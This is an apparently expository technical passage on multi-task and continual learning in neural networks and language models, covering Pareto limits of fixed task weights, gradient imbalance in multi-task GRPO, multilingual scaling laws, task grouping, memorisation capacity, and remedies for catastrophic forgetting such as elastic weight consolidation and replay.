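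The main reply is a theoretical limit that *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) had already pointed out: fixed task weights cannot reach every point on a Pareto front that bends inwards. Suppose a network can achieve only three pairs of losses: (1, 9), (9, 1) and (6, 6). The balanced pair is Pareto optimal, and a developer who cannot accept a loss above 6 on either task would choose it. But with equal weights it averages 6 while the lopsided pairs average 5, and any other weighting lowers the average of one lopsided pair further while the balanced pair stays at 6. Training on a weighted sum therefore never ends at the balanced pair.

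Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, studied when such dents appear in linear networks where all tasks share one layer and each task has its own output. If the shared layer has fewer units than there are tasks, the front generally has points that no fixed weights can reach, especially balanced ones. In an experiment on real data, special methods found balanced solutions that fixed weights missed. If the layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, every task can reach its best loss at the same time, and any positive task weights lead to that solution.

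This limits the critique without refuting it. Special methods can have an advantage when a network is too small for its tasks, but none appeared in Xin and colleagues' translation models, which were deliberately small. The stronger practical objection, which they concede, is the amount of computation needed to search for good task weights. Nine mixtures cover two tasks fairly well, but ten tasks with only three candidate weights each have 59,049 combinations, and a collection may have hundreds of tasks.

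### Unequal gradients in language models

Most of this debate concerned small networks that started from random weights. Recent work on large language models mainly uses RL, especially the algorithm GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, and a reward function scores each one. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

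According to *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026), gradients from different tasks interfere less in RL than in SFT, but one task can still dominate the rest if its gradients are much larger. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, using three Qwen (Alibaba) and Llama (Meta) models with 3 to 7 billion weights. They used two task mixtures, one of programming, arithmetic puzzles, competition mathematics and financial questions, and the other of three mathematical datasets of different difficulty. Each task was equally likely to supply a prompt.

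In the 7-billion-weight Qwen model, the squared length of the programming gradient was up to 15 times that of the mathematics gradient. In the mathematical mixture, the squared length of the gradient for simple arithmetic was up to 33 times that of the others. At that maximum, the arithmetic gradient is about 5.7 times as long, as if arithmetic alone had a step size 5.7 times larger. If a developer lowers the overall step size to keep arithmetic stable, the model learns the harder problems too slowly.

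The tasks with large gradients were not always those with the most to gain. Wu and colleagues measured gain as the rise in training reward around a given step. Programming had among the lowest gains in its mixture, and arithmetic had the lowest in its own after the first half of training. When they gave more prompts to the tasks with larger gradients, average accuracy fell in five of the six comparisons, by up to 3.7 percentage points, and rose by 0.9 points in the sixth. Rewards, advantages and text length did not explain why some tasks have larger gradients than others.

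The length of a gradient can be a misleading measure of how much a task has left to learn, because it also depends on the scale and steepness of the loss. In the model with one weight, both gradients have a length of 3.6 at $\theta = -0.8$, although task 1 could still lower its loss by 3.24 and task 2 by only 0.36. Wu and colleagues left correcting the imbalance to others, so their experiments show that it exists but not how much it reduces accuracy.

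GRPO has another source of imbalance. If all the answers to a prompt are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes no gradient. Suppose a batch has 64 prompts from each of two tasks, and this happens to 48 prompts from the first task and 16 from the second. The first task then has 16 useful prompts and the second has 48, so the second has three times the influence even though the batch is evenly split.

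Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task GRPO*, correct for this by drawing prompts until the useful ones match the intended proportions. Their method also changes the proportions during training to favour tasks with low rewards or slow improvement. A setting, $\lambda$, controls how much low rewards count compared with slow improvement. When they put all the emphasis on the currently worst task, almost the entire batch went to that task until another became worse.

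They first trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on number puzzles, logic puzzles and a task that involves finding the rule behind a few examples. Accuracy on the worst of the three tasks was at least 6 percentage points higher than with any alternative, and average accuracy was no worse. When they used easy, medium and hard versions of each task, nine in all, the strongest emphasis on weak tasks raised worst-task accuracy 16 points above plain GRPO and 6 points above DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards useless prompts without regard to task. Here, though, average accuracy fell as $\lambda$ rose. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, rule-finding and science questions reached DAPO's final worst-task accuracy of 25% in 5.5 hours, compared with 13.3 hours for DAPO.

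These comparisons are between different ways of training one model on every task, so they do not measure negative transfer against specialists. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) do measure it in *ASTOR*, a study of programming work. They trained two Qwen models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, on four tasks: predicting a program's inputs and outputs, writing code, writing tests for code, and describing code changes in a short message. Their method gives more prompts to a task when its rewards vary a lot, which suggests that the model can sometimes solve it, and when its gradient agrees with those of other tasks. It also uses a KL penalty to set a separate limit for each task on how far the model may drift from its starting behaviour. The table averages the ten measures Chen and colleagues used to score the models, and the recovery rates are calculated from these averages.

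| Model | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Recovery rate | Qwen3-8B | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.6 | 0% | 36.4 | 0% |
| Plain joint training | 34.3 | 59% | 41.2 | 70% |
| ASTOR | 38.7 | 105% | 44.3 | 115% |
| Four specialists, each at its own job | 38.1 | 100% | 43.3 | 100% |

All runs lasted 400 steps, so the jointly trained models had on average a quarter as much training on each task as a specialist. This could explain some of plain joint training's shortfall, but not why ASTOR reached the specialists' level in the same number of steps. The older model also showed direct evidence of interference. After plain joint training, its tests covered 25.9% of the lines of code, while a specialist trained only to describe code changes, and never to write tests, reached 29.2%. The newer model did not show this pattern.

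Chen and colleagues also tracked gradient conflict between the tasks on the older model. The gradient for writing tests opposed those of other tasks throughout training, with cosine similarities that dropped below −0.4. ASTOR's tests still covered 32.3% of the lines, compared with 30.8% for the test-writing specialist, so strong and lasting gradient conflict does not have to lead to negative transfer.

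### What better weighting can repair

A developer can tell a weighting fault from a real trade-off by varying the task weights. If some setting improves every task, the earlier model was not on the Pareto front. This was the case for French and Romanian, and ASTOR's results suggest the same, since on the newer model it scored higher than plain joint training on all ten measures. However, both language-model studies compared their methods with joint training that mixed tasks evenly or followed a curriculum, not with carefully tuned fixed proportions. Xin and colleagues' results suggest that a good fixed mixture might achieve part of the gains. For a large collective this may matter little, because a method that finds good proportions within one run is useful even if an exhaustive search could have found them.

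Editing gradient directions may bring a further gain. Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, applied PCGrad separately to each component of a language model. Ordinary PCGrad would miss a conflict within one component if the two gradients agreed overall. In RL on mathematics, general chat and following instructions, the per-component version raised average scores over plain mixing by 4.3 points for a Llama model and 4.5 for a Qwen model. They mostly took their training settings from earlier work, so the old question about tuning remains open here.

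Their experiments also show a shortfall that changing the proportions did not remove. A Qwen model trained on 90% mathematics and 10% chat still did worse at mathematics than one trained on mathematics alone. French and Chinese traded off along the whole curve, and ASTOR's version of the older Qwen model scored 35.2 on the main measure for change descriptions, well below the specialist's 41.2. Some of this competition may be for training time, which a longer run could ease. Multi-Task GRPO, for instance, shifts practice from easy tasks to hard ones within a fixed number of steps. The rest is competition for the network's weights, which Xin and colleagues could relieve only by enlarging the model. Computing per-task gradients had slowed their training from about 12 steps per second to 5, and when they used the same time to train a network four times as deep, both languages improved.

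## Model size and the balance of help and harm

The gain from Xin and colleagues' deeper network suggests that interference may often be a symptom of a model that is too small. A simple case shows how size could matter. A network has to output two numbers, $x_1$ for one task and $x_2$ for another, each with a variance of 1, but its middle layer has a single unit and can pass on only one number. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are unrelated, the fairest choice is to pass on their sum, which leaves half of each task's variance unexplained. If they have a positive correlation $\rho$, the unexplained share is

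$$\frac{1-\rho}{2}$$

which is 0.1 when $\rho = 0.8$. A second unit removes the error on both tasks, whatever the correlation.

A network's features are the quantities it computes in its middle layers. Tasks that need the same features can share weights with little interference, while tasks that need different features compete for weights until the network is large enough for all of them. Most real tasks have some features in common and need others of their own. The dataset *Open X-Embodiment* (2023), for example, pools more than a million recorded movements from 22 types of robot. A single model trained on all of them can use the same features to locate a cup for every robot arm, but it needs extra capacity to compute the different motor commands that arms with different joints need to lift it.

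### The curse of multilinguality

Researchers have studied this competition longest in models that learn many languages. Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, trained models of a fixed size on between 7 and 100 languages. They then tested whether the models could judge how two sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from the other. Going from 7 to 15 languages improved the results, especially for languages with little text, such as Swahili and Urdu. Beyond 15, accuracy fell in every language, and the average dropped from 71.8% with 7 languages to 67.7% with 100. Conneau and colleagues called this the curse of multilinguality. According to *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026), other groups found the same pattern in translation systems and in a study of 250 languages.

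To test whether limited capacity was the cause, Conneau and colleagues widened the network as they added languages, from 768 units per layer for 7 languages to 960 for 30 and 1,152 for 100. The 30-language model caught up with the 7-language one, but the 100-language model did not. They attributed this to its vocabulary, which was 150,000 tokens in every model. In a separate test with 100 languages, they enlarged the vocabulary from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens and shrank the rest of the network to keep the total number of weights the same. Accuracy rose by 2.8%, so performance depends on how the weights are divided between the vocabulary and the rest of the network, as well as on their total number.

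The drop from 71.8% to 67.7% has the same ambiguity as the invented law scores at the start, because each language also makes up a smaller part of the training data when there are 100 of them. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, separated the two effects. They ran 774 training experiments with models of 10 million to 8 billion weights. To measure how a source language $s$ affects a target language $t$, they first trained a model on $d$ = 42 billion tokens of the target alone. They then trained a second model on equal parts of both languages and recorded how many tokens, $d_{\text{bi}}$, it needed to reach the same loss on the target:

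$$\text{transfer score}_{s\to t} = \frac{2d - d_{\text{bi}}}{d}$$

A score of zero means that the bilingual model needed 84 billion tokens. Half of those were in the target language, the same number the first model needed, so the source language made no difference. At a score of −0.25, the bilingual model needed 94.5 billion tokens, including about 5 billion more in the target language than the first model. A positive score means that training on the source language replaced some of the training on the target language.

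Longpre and colleagues published scores for all 1,444 combinations of 38 languages. They measured fewer than a hundred directly, on models with 2 billion weights, and predicted the others from how further training on one language changed a multilingual model's loss on the rest. Close relatives such as Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese helped one another. The average score was −0.23 for pairs with the same script and −0.39 for pairs with different scripts, so a typical pair interfered somewhat even when the amount of practice was equal. Across all pairs, how much language A helped B was almost unrelated to how much B helped A (a correlation of −0.11), an asymmetry that Hanneke and Kpotufe's theory allows for. Russian and Ukrainian, which share a language family and a script, helped each other about equally.

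Larger models had better scores. The harm that English did to Chinese shrank as the models grew, but longer training left the gap between helpful and harmful pairs about the same.

### What more languages cost

To estimate how much larger a model must be to take in more languages, Longpre and colleagues fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from the size of the model and the amount of data. With $K$ languages in equal shares, $N$ weights and $D_t$ tokens per language, the loss on a language is

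$$L = L_\infty + A\,\frac{K^{\phi}}{N^{\alpha}} + B\,\frac{K^{\psi}}{D_t^{\beta}}$$

$L_\infty$ is the loss that a larger model or more data cannot remove. The estimate of $\phi$ is 0.11, which means that each added language takes up some capacity, and the estimate of $\psi$ is −0.04, which means that each language needs slightly less text of its own when trained with others. To cover four times as many languages without raising the loss on any of them, a developer needs 1.4 times the weights and 2.74 times the total tokens, which is 32% less text per language.

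Four separate models, each covering a quarter of the languages, would need four times the weights and training computation of one such model. The single large model needs 1.4 times the weights but 3.84 times the computation (1.4 × 2.74). Pooling the languages therefore saves 65% of the storage but only about 4% of the training computation.

Extrapolated to a hundredfold increase in languages, the formula gives about three times the weights and 28 times the tokens. If jobs behaved like languages, one moderately larger model could do the work of a very varied collective. This may not hold, because the formula was fitted to mixtures of at most 50 languages, and texts in different languages are largely about the same world, while contract law and protein chemistry have less in common.

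Training on other languages also stops helping once a language has enough text of its own. At 2 billion weights, a model trained first on many languages and then on one did better at first than a model trained on that language from scratch. The model trained from scratch overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Longpre and colleagues don't explain why, but in Baxter's formula, too, a task with ample data gains little from shared features.

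Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026) challenge the idea that languages must crowd each other out in *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure*. A model represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers whose length is the vector's dimension. They prove that the number of dimensions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of languages, even if every language must have the same pattern of similarities between concepts and translations must lie closer to each other than to any other word. For 7,000 languages, 30 extra dimensions are enough. Their construction appends a short vector for the language to the vector for the meaning. The language vector can be short because the number of well-separated directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

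Bafna and colleagues conclude that the curse seen in practice comes from data and training conditions. The proof rules out a lack of dimensions as an explanation, but it doesn't address how many weights are needed to store each language's words and grammar, or guarantee that training will produce such an arrangement. Existing models evidently fall short of it. *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation* (2026) found that multilingual models were worse than single-language models at picking the right sense of an ambiguous word in both English and Spanish. The multilingual models' vectors were less evenly spread out, their vocabularies split more words into several tokens, and in Spanish they also had less capacity for attention, the mechanism by which a model relates words to their context. Together these differences statistically accounted for the gap, but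 such a correlation can't establish the cause.

### When competition turns into a gain

Text, speech, images and computer code differ more than languages do. Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, trained over 250 models on such types of data, known as modalities, alone and in pairs. For a model trained on equal amounts of modalities $i$ and $j$, they fitted the average loss

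$$L_{ij} = \frac{L_i + L_j}{2} - C_{ij} + \frac{A_{ij}}{N^{\alpha_{ij}}} + \frac{B_{ij}}{(|D_i|+|D_j|)^{\beta_{ij}}}$$

$L_i$ and $L_j$ are the losses of two separate models of the same size, each trained on as many tokens of its modality as the mixed model sees. $C_{ij}$ is the gain from what the modalities have in common. The last two terms measure competition, and they shrink as the number of weights $N$ and the number of tokens $|D_i|+|D_j|$ grow. For example, with invented numbers, if $C_{ij}$ is 0.05 and the competition terms add up to 0.08 in a small model and 0.04 in a large one, mixing raises the average loss by 0.03 in the small model and lowers it by 0.01 in the large one.

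Aghajanyan and colleagues fitted the formula on models of up to 6.7 billion weights. For speech and text, it predicted that the crossing point needing the least compute would be at 28.35 billion weights and 45.12 billion tokens. They then trained a 30-billion-weight model on slightly more data than the formula required, and it did better than the average of separate speech and text models of the same size. This is good evidence, since the prediction was for a model much larger than those used to fit the formula, and one model replaced two.

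Models also sometimes stopped improving on one modality while they continued to learn the other, though this happened less often in larger models. In a model with 2.7 billion weights, progress on speech stalled for about 15,000 training steps.

The formula assumes a crossover, so finding one is less of a discovery than it might seem. As *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) points out, the formula treats the gain as a constant while competition fades with scale, so any two modalities with a positive $C_{ij}$ must eventually cross over. Aghajanyan and colleagues tested the crossover for only one pair. The formula also describes the average of two losses, so the mixture could still hurt one modality after the average has crossed over.

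Later work offers some evidence that the pattern is general but doesn't settle the question. In 2025, Shukor and colleagues trained 457 models on images and text and found that differences between network designs mostly disappeared at scale. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* treats this as a hint of a similar threshold. It also warns that several studies added plain text to their image-text pairs, which changed both the mixture and the amount of data.

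*Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (2026) reports that models' scores on HumanEval, a programming test, improve more slowly with additional training data if that data lacks code or mathematics. The effect of leaving out code is expected, but the effect of leaving out mathematics suggests that transfer between domains can change the rate of learning. If so, the value of transfer would grow with the amount of data instead of staying constant.

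### Which tasks help each other

A developer who cannot use a much larger model might instead choose which tasks to train together. In *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?*, Standley, Zamir and colleagues (2019) tried every combination of five tasks on pictures of building interiors: labelling objects, estimating distance, estimating the direction in which surfaces face, finding keypoints, and finding edges. They used one network with about 4 million weights and another with 16.5 million. For each pair of tasks, they compared a shared network with two single-task networks that each required half as much computation. Positive numbers in the table are improvements.

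| Effect of sharing | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| On edges, when trained with object labels | −34.6% | +27.8% |
| On object labels, when trained with edges | +3.1% | 0.0% |
| On keypoints, when trained with surface direction | +1.4% | +89.0% |
| On surface direction, when trained with keypoints | 0.0% | −10.1% |
| Average of all 20 effects | −1.2% | +13.5% |
| Number of effects above zero | 11 | 12 |

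Standley and colleagues concluded that tasks are much more likely to benefit from sharing in the larger network. The averages support this, and the number of pairs with a net gain rose from five to eight out of ten. But the numbers of individual gains and losses hardly changed. A few very large gains, mostly in edges, raised the average, while surface direction did worse when sharing with three of its four partners. Surface direction was also the most helpful partner for the other tasks, so dropping it because of its own losses would have hurt them.

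Results for the smaller network had a correlation of only 0.08 with those for the larger one, so a trial on a small model could mislead a developer about a large one. Some of this instability may come from the training itself, because Standley and colleagues weighted the tasks equally and did not tune the settings. More worryingly for rare tasks, sharing helped less when the team used only 5% of the pictures, and 12 of the 20 effects were harmful. Researchers commonly expect pooling to help most when data are scarce.

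The result also depends on the baseline. The smaller network did 19% worse on all five tasks together than five single-task networks of its own size, but 0.3% better than five networks that each required a fifth of the computation.

The best solution was often a few networks, each trained on a well-chosen group of tasks, rather than one network for everything or one for each task. With the smaller network design, the best grouping outperformed five full-size single-task networks and took half as much computation to run. Finding that grouping required training a network on each of the 31 possible combinations of the five tasks, and 20 tasks would have more than a million combinations. Estimating the performance of larger groups from the results for pairs worked nearly as well, and 20 tasks have only 190 pairs.

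### How many lessons fit

A fixed number of weights can hold only a limited amount of information, however well the tasks suit each other. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues measured this limit in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) by training models on random sequences. Random data have no pattern to generalise from, so a model can predict them better than chance only if it has memorised them. As the datasets grew, the amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight in models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion weights.

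Other methods give lower figures. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Allen-Zhu and Li found that models trained on artificial facts stored about 2 bits of knowledge per weight. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) puts the figure at about 0.8 for a small network that memorised random labels. LoRA adapters are small sets of extra weights trained on top of a frozen model, and *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports at least 2 bits per adapter weight on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. These figures measure different things and none is a universal constant, but they agree to within a factor of five.

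At 2 bits per weight, a model with a trillion weights holds $2 \times 10^{12}$ bits. If a lesson takes 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, the model has room for two billion lessons. A million copies that each learned ten lessons a day would together fill an empty model in 200 days. It would take 360 days at 3.6 bits per weight and 80 days at 0.8.

The estimate assumes that the model starts empty, but a real model already holds what it learned from its original training text. It also assumes that training stores every lesson at full density, which takes repetition. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* also summarises work by Lu and colleagues, who estimated that a model would need about a trillion weights to memorise all the facts in the public database Wikidata, even if it saw each fact 100 times. A model given too many lessons at once may not fully learn any of them. In the adapter experiments, several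 smaller models trained on the largest set of random sequences had not completely memorised any of the sequences after 16,000 steps.

Other assumptions make the estimate too pessimistic. It counts every lesson as new, although many copies will learn the same thing, and it assumes that the model never discards outdated lessons. Most importantly, it treats lessons as unrelated facts. A table of all products of two three-digit numbers has 810,000 entries of up to 20 bits each, or about 16 million bits, but a short multiplication procedure can produce every entry. No such procedure can produce a list of unrelated phone numbers. If 900 of the 1,000 bits in a typical lesson were common to the whole field and only 100 were specific to the case, the model would store the common part once, and its capacity would last about 2,000 days instead of 200.

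Models may not find this common structure while they still have room to memorise. Morris and colleagues found that their models memorised until they reached capacity, and only then began to generalise and to memorise less about individual examples. Limited capacity can therefore lead a model to learn shared rules, and a collective that fills its model might lose unusual details, such as one client's preferences, before it loses general skills.

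The storage limit also seems unlikely to explain the interference with test-writing in Chen and colleagues' older Qwen model after joint training. At 2 bits per weight, its 7 billion weights hold 14 billion bits. Even if each of the 400 training steps had scored 1,000 attempts, and every score had carried 10 bits, the rewards would have supplied only 4 million bits. Storing them in a full model would displace less than 0.03% of its contents. The more likely cause is that training changed weights that test-writing already depended on.

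## Forgetting when lessons arrive one after another

In joint training, every task supplies examples throughout, so if performance on one task gets worse, the training loss rises and later steps can repair the damage. In a working collective, lessons arrive over time. One copy may finish a month of programming in March, and another may start on tax returns in April. A developer who wants to keep the shared model up to date will train it on each batch of lessons as it comes in. If a batch contains only new work, the loss no longer includes the old tasks, and the order of training matters.

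### How new training overwrites an old skill

Suppose a model has two weights, $u$ and $v$, and has already learned coding, for which the loss is

$$L_A = (u-1)^2 + 0.01\,(v-1)^2$$

Training has brought both weights to 1, where this loss is zero. Coding depends heavily on $u$ and hardly at all on $v$. The next lessons are about tax, with the loss

$$L_B = (u+v)^2$$

Any two weights that add up to zero solve the tax task perfectly. At the starting point, the tax loss is 4 and its gradient is the same for both weights, so training on tax alone lowers them equally until both reach 0, where the coding loss is 1.01. The weights $u = 1$, $v = -1$ solve the tax task equally well, with a coding loss of only 0.04. Training doesn't move towards them because the gradient of the tax loss contains no information about which weight coding depends on.

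The test for gradient conflict doesn't detect this danger either. Training has already minimised the coding loss, so at the starting point the coding gradient is zero, and so is its inner product with the tax gradient. The harm comes from the curvature of the coding loss and grows with the square of the distance moved. An update that lowers both weights by 0.01 raises the coding loss by about 0.0001, but ten such updates raise it by about 0.01, a hundred times as much. A developer who checks the old skills after every small update may therefore see almost no change at first.

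Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the problem in *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks* (1989). They trained a small network on the sums that add one to a single digit, then on the sums that add two. The network learned the new sums but quickly lost the old ones. Even its answers to 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which belonged to both sets, got worse at first.

### Elastic weight consolidation

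A large network usually has many settings of its weights that solve a new task, and some of them lie close to the old solution. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed a way to find one of these. Their method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), adds a penalty to the new task's loss:

$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2}\,F_i\,\big(\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i}\big)^2$$

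Here $\theta^*_A$ stands for the weights after training on the old task, and $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts compared with the new one. The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each weight back to its old value, and $F_i$ sets the stiffness of the spring. It is an entry of the Fisher information matrix:

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y\mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

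The average runs over the old task's inputs $x$ and the model's answers $y$. If a small change in weight $i$ barely changes the probabilities of the answers, $F_i$ is close to zero and the weight can move freely. Near a minimum, $F_i$ also approximates the second derivative of the old task's loss, the curvature that caused the harm in the example. Developers can compute $F_i$ from ordinary gradients, so it is practical even for large models.

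In the example, the second derivatives of the coding loss are 2 for $u$ and 0.02 for $v$. If $F_i$ takes these values and $\lambda = 1$, training on tax ends near $u = 0.98$, $v = -0.96$, with a coding loss of 0.04 and a tax loss below 0.001. Joint training on both tasks would reach the same point. An equally strong penalty on both weights would only stop them earlier on the original path, for instance at 0.5 each, where the coding loss is 0.25 and the tax loss is still 1.

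Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. They made each new task by scrambling the pixels of every image in a new fixed pattern, so the tasks were equally hard but needed different solutions. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier patterns, and with a penalty equally stiff for every weight, it couldn't learn the later ones properly. With EWC, it learned many patterns in a row with only a modest rise in errors. A replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, found much less forgetting too, though the network learned new tasks slightly more slowly.

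In a harder test, a network learned ten Atari games by reinforcement learning. The score for each game ranged from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better. Without EWC, the total score across all ten games stayed below 1 because the network forgot each game as it learned the next. With EWC, it learned to play several. The system also had a few weights reserved for each game and a separate memory of recent play, so EWC was not solely responsible for the improvement.

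The penalty treats each weight separately, so it can underestimate the damage. If a task's loss is $(u-v)^2$ for two weights $u$ and $v$ that start out equal, raising $u$ by 1 and lowering $v$ by 1 increases the loss by 4, but the separate estimates add up to only 2. In a network where thousands of weights interact, the error can be much larger.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues suggested giving each old task its own penalty, but these penalties add up over a long sequence of tasks. If 100 tasks each add a stiffness of 1 to the same weight, a new task has to pull 100 times as hard to move it the same distance as it would after one task. Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues (2018), in *Progress & Compress*, warned that accumulated penalties can hold the weights so tightly that new learning suffers. Separate penalties also require storing the old weights and the values of $F_i$ for every task, which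 takes 28 gigabytes per task for a model with 7 billion weights at two bytes per number.

Some of this stiffness comes from counting the same data twice. Huszár (2017) pointed out in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation* that the weights after the second task already reflect the penalty for the first, so applying both penalties during the third task counts the first task twice. This favours the oldest tasks. Huszár derived a single penalty, centred on the latest weights, that adds up the stiffness from all past tasks. It needs a fixed amount of storage, but the total stiffness still grows with every task.

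Schwarz and colleagues limited the growth by shrinking the old total before adding each new task:

$$F^*_k = \gamma F^*_{k-1} + F_k, \qquad \gamma < 1$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a stiffness of 1 from each task, the total never exceeds 10. But a task's contribution falls to 12% of its original value after 20 more tasks, so the oldest tasks gradually lose their protection. Schwarz and colleagues consider this necessary because a network of fixed size has to make room for new tasks. A collective with thousands of tasks that uses EWC must therefore choose between a model that barely changes and one that slowly forgets its oldest tasks, unless new tasks can use weights that no earlier task needed.

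### Replay

Replay puts the old tasks back into the loss. The developer stores examples from each task, usually prompts with correct answers, and mixes some of them into later training. In the two-weight example, mixing coding records with the tax records would produce a gradient as soon as $u$ moved away from 1, and training would correct the damage.

Stored text takes up little space, so the main drawback of replay is the added training time. Suppose each task has 5,000 new examples and the developer also replays 50 from every earlier task. After 100 tasks, training on the next one includes 5,000 old examples, which doubles the amount of training. After 1,000 tasks, it includes 50,000, and training takes eleven times as long as without replay. Kirkpatrick and colleagues considered replay impractical for large numbers of tasks because of this growth. Limiting the total to 500 old examples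 would keep the added training time constant, but after 1,000 tasks, at least half of them would have no examples in the replayed set.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested how well a small amount of replay prevents forgetting. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the eight tasks of TRACE, a benchmark for continual learning, in a fixed order. The tasks include classifying central-bank statements, summarising meetings, completing Python code and simplifying German news, and each had 5,000 training examples.

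In their method, the developer keeps the old prompts. After each task, the current model writes new answers to them, a scorer ranks these answers, and the best ones become replay examples in the next round of ordinary SFT. The table compares this with replaying the stored correct answers.

| Replayed examples | Amount | Backward transfer | Final average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain sequential SFT) | 0% | −13.93 | 55.02 |
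| Stored answers | 1% | −4.27 | 62.57 |
| The model's own best answers | 1% | −2.29 | 65.45 |
| Stored answers | 10% | −1.37 | 66.08 |
| The model's own best answers | 10% | −0.65 | 65.92 |

Without replay, the model ended with 28% on the central-bank statements, less than the 33% expected from guessing among three answers. Replaying 1% of stored answers removed more than two thirds of the forgetting. Using the model's own answers instead removed some of the rest, probably because they keep it closer to its previous behaviour. At 10%, the model's own answers still led to less forgetting than stored answers, but the final score was no better. The benefit also depended on the quality of the model's answers. When Chen and colleagues replayed the worst-scoring ones, backward transfer at 10% fell to −3.47, below the result for stored answers.

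Another method, which keeps the model close to a teacher copy of itself, had a backward transfer of −1.00, better than either kind of replay at 1%. But the model trained this way learned much less about summarising meetings, scoring 28 compared with about 60 for the others, and its final average was 61.23.

At the 1% level, training on the last task included about 50 of the model's own old answers, or about seven for each earlier task. Seven examples can hardly reteach a task, so much of the lost score may have come from forgetting something shallow, such as the expected answer format, while the underlying skill survived. Chen and colleagues cite a finding by Zheng and colleagues that ten examples are enough to restore the format of a model's answers. Seven examples could not restore many of the details in a collective's lessons, such as the preferences of hundreds of clients. Chen and colleagues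 also tested only one order of tasks, on models with 7 to 8 billion weights.

Replay is harder when the developer doesn't have the old data. Companies that publish a model's weights rarely publish the examples used to fine-tune it, so an outside firm that trains the model on medical questions cannot replay those examples. Ding and Wang (2025), in *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting*, had the model generate substitutes. They gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct only the marker that opens a user's turn, and it continued the text, generating 100,000 plausible requests. Three models then wrote and judged the answers.

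Ding and Wang trained the Llama model on a mixture of 83% such general data and 17% medical data. Its average on four general tests was 39.2, up from 39.0 before training. When public datasets replaced the regenerated requests, the average was between 35.9 and 38.8. This suggests that replayed data should resemble what the model originally learned from. But the mixture contained almost five general examples for every medical one, far more replay than on TRACE. The results also cover only the general tests, so they do not show how well the model learned medicine.

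### NVIDIA's sequence of training stages

NVIDIA has published two detailed accounts of training one model on different domains in turn. In the earlier one, *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) first used SFT to train models with 8 and 14 billion weights on all the domains together. They then ran five stages of RL, one each for human preferences, instruction following, mathematics, competitive programming and software repair. They argued that RL resists forgetting mainly because the model generates its own training text, so old behaviour that still earns rewards keeps appearing in that text.

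The table tracks one of the 8-billion-weight models. ArenaHard measures how much a judge prefers the model's answers. IFEval checks whether answers obey precise instructions, such as a word limit. AIME is a mathematics competition, LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems, and SWE-bench Verified consists of bugs in real software.

| After training on | ArenaHard | IFEval | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v6 | SWE-bench Verified |
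|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All domains (SFT) | 70.0 | 70.8 | 72.8 | 56.7 | 26.1 |
| Human preferences | 90.1 | 50.1 | 75.0 | 67.2 | 28.2 |
| Instructions | 88.0 | 90.4 | 75.2 | 66.7 | 28.3 |
| Mathematics | 87.0 | 92.1 | 81.9 | 67.4 | 30.6 |
| Programming | 87.8 | 90.7 | 80.5 | 71.5 | 31.6 |
| Software repair | 87.9 | 90.2 | 80.1 | 71.1 | 37.2 |

The model retained most skills well through the later stages. Backward transfer over the five RL stages works out to −1.15. This is much better than the −13.93 for plain sequential SFT on TRACE, but the tasks and models differ, and the RL stages improved skills the model already had.

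The largest loss came before the instruction stage, so that average doesn't include it. Training on human preferences lowered the IFEval score by 20.7 points. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to similar prompts in the two domains and to a conflict between the rewards, since the answer people like best doesn't always follow the instructions exactly. The instruction stage then raised the IFEval score by more than it had fallen, and lowered the ArenaHard score by only 2.1 points.

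This success depended on the order of the stages and on a lot of manual tuning. When Wang and colleagues put the instruction stage before the preference stage, the results were much worse. They removed math prompts from the preference stage after finding that these prompts lowered the AIME score by 2%. A simple reward for following instructions also harmed answer quality, because a badly written summary can still meet its word limit. So for models that always reason at length before answering, they combined this reward with a quality score.

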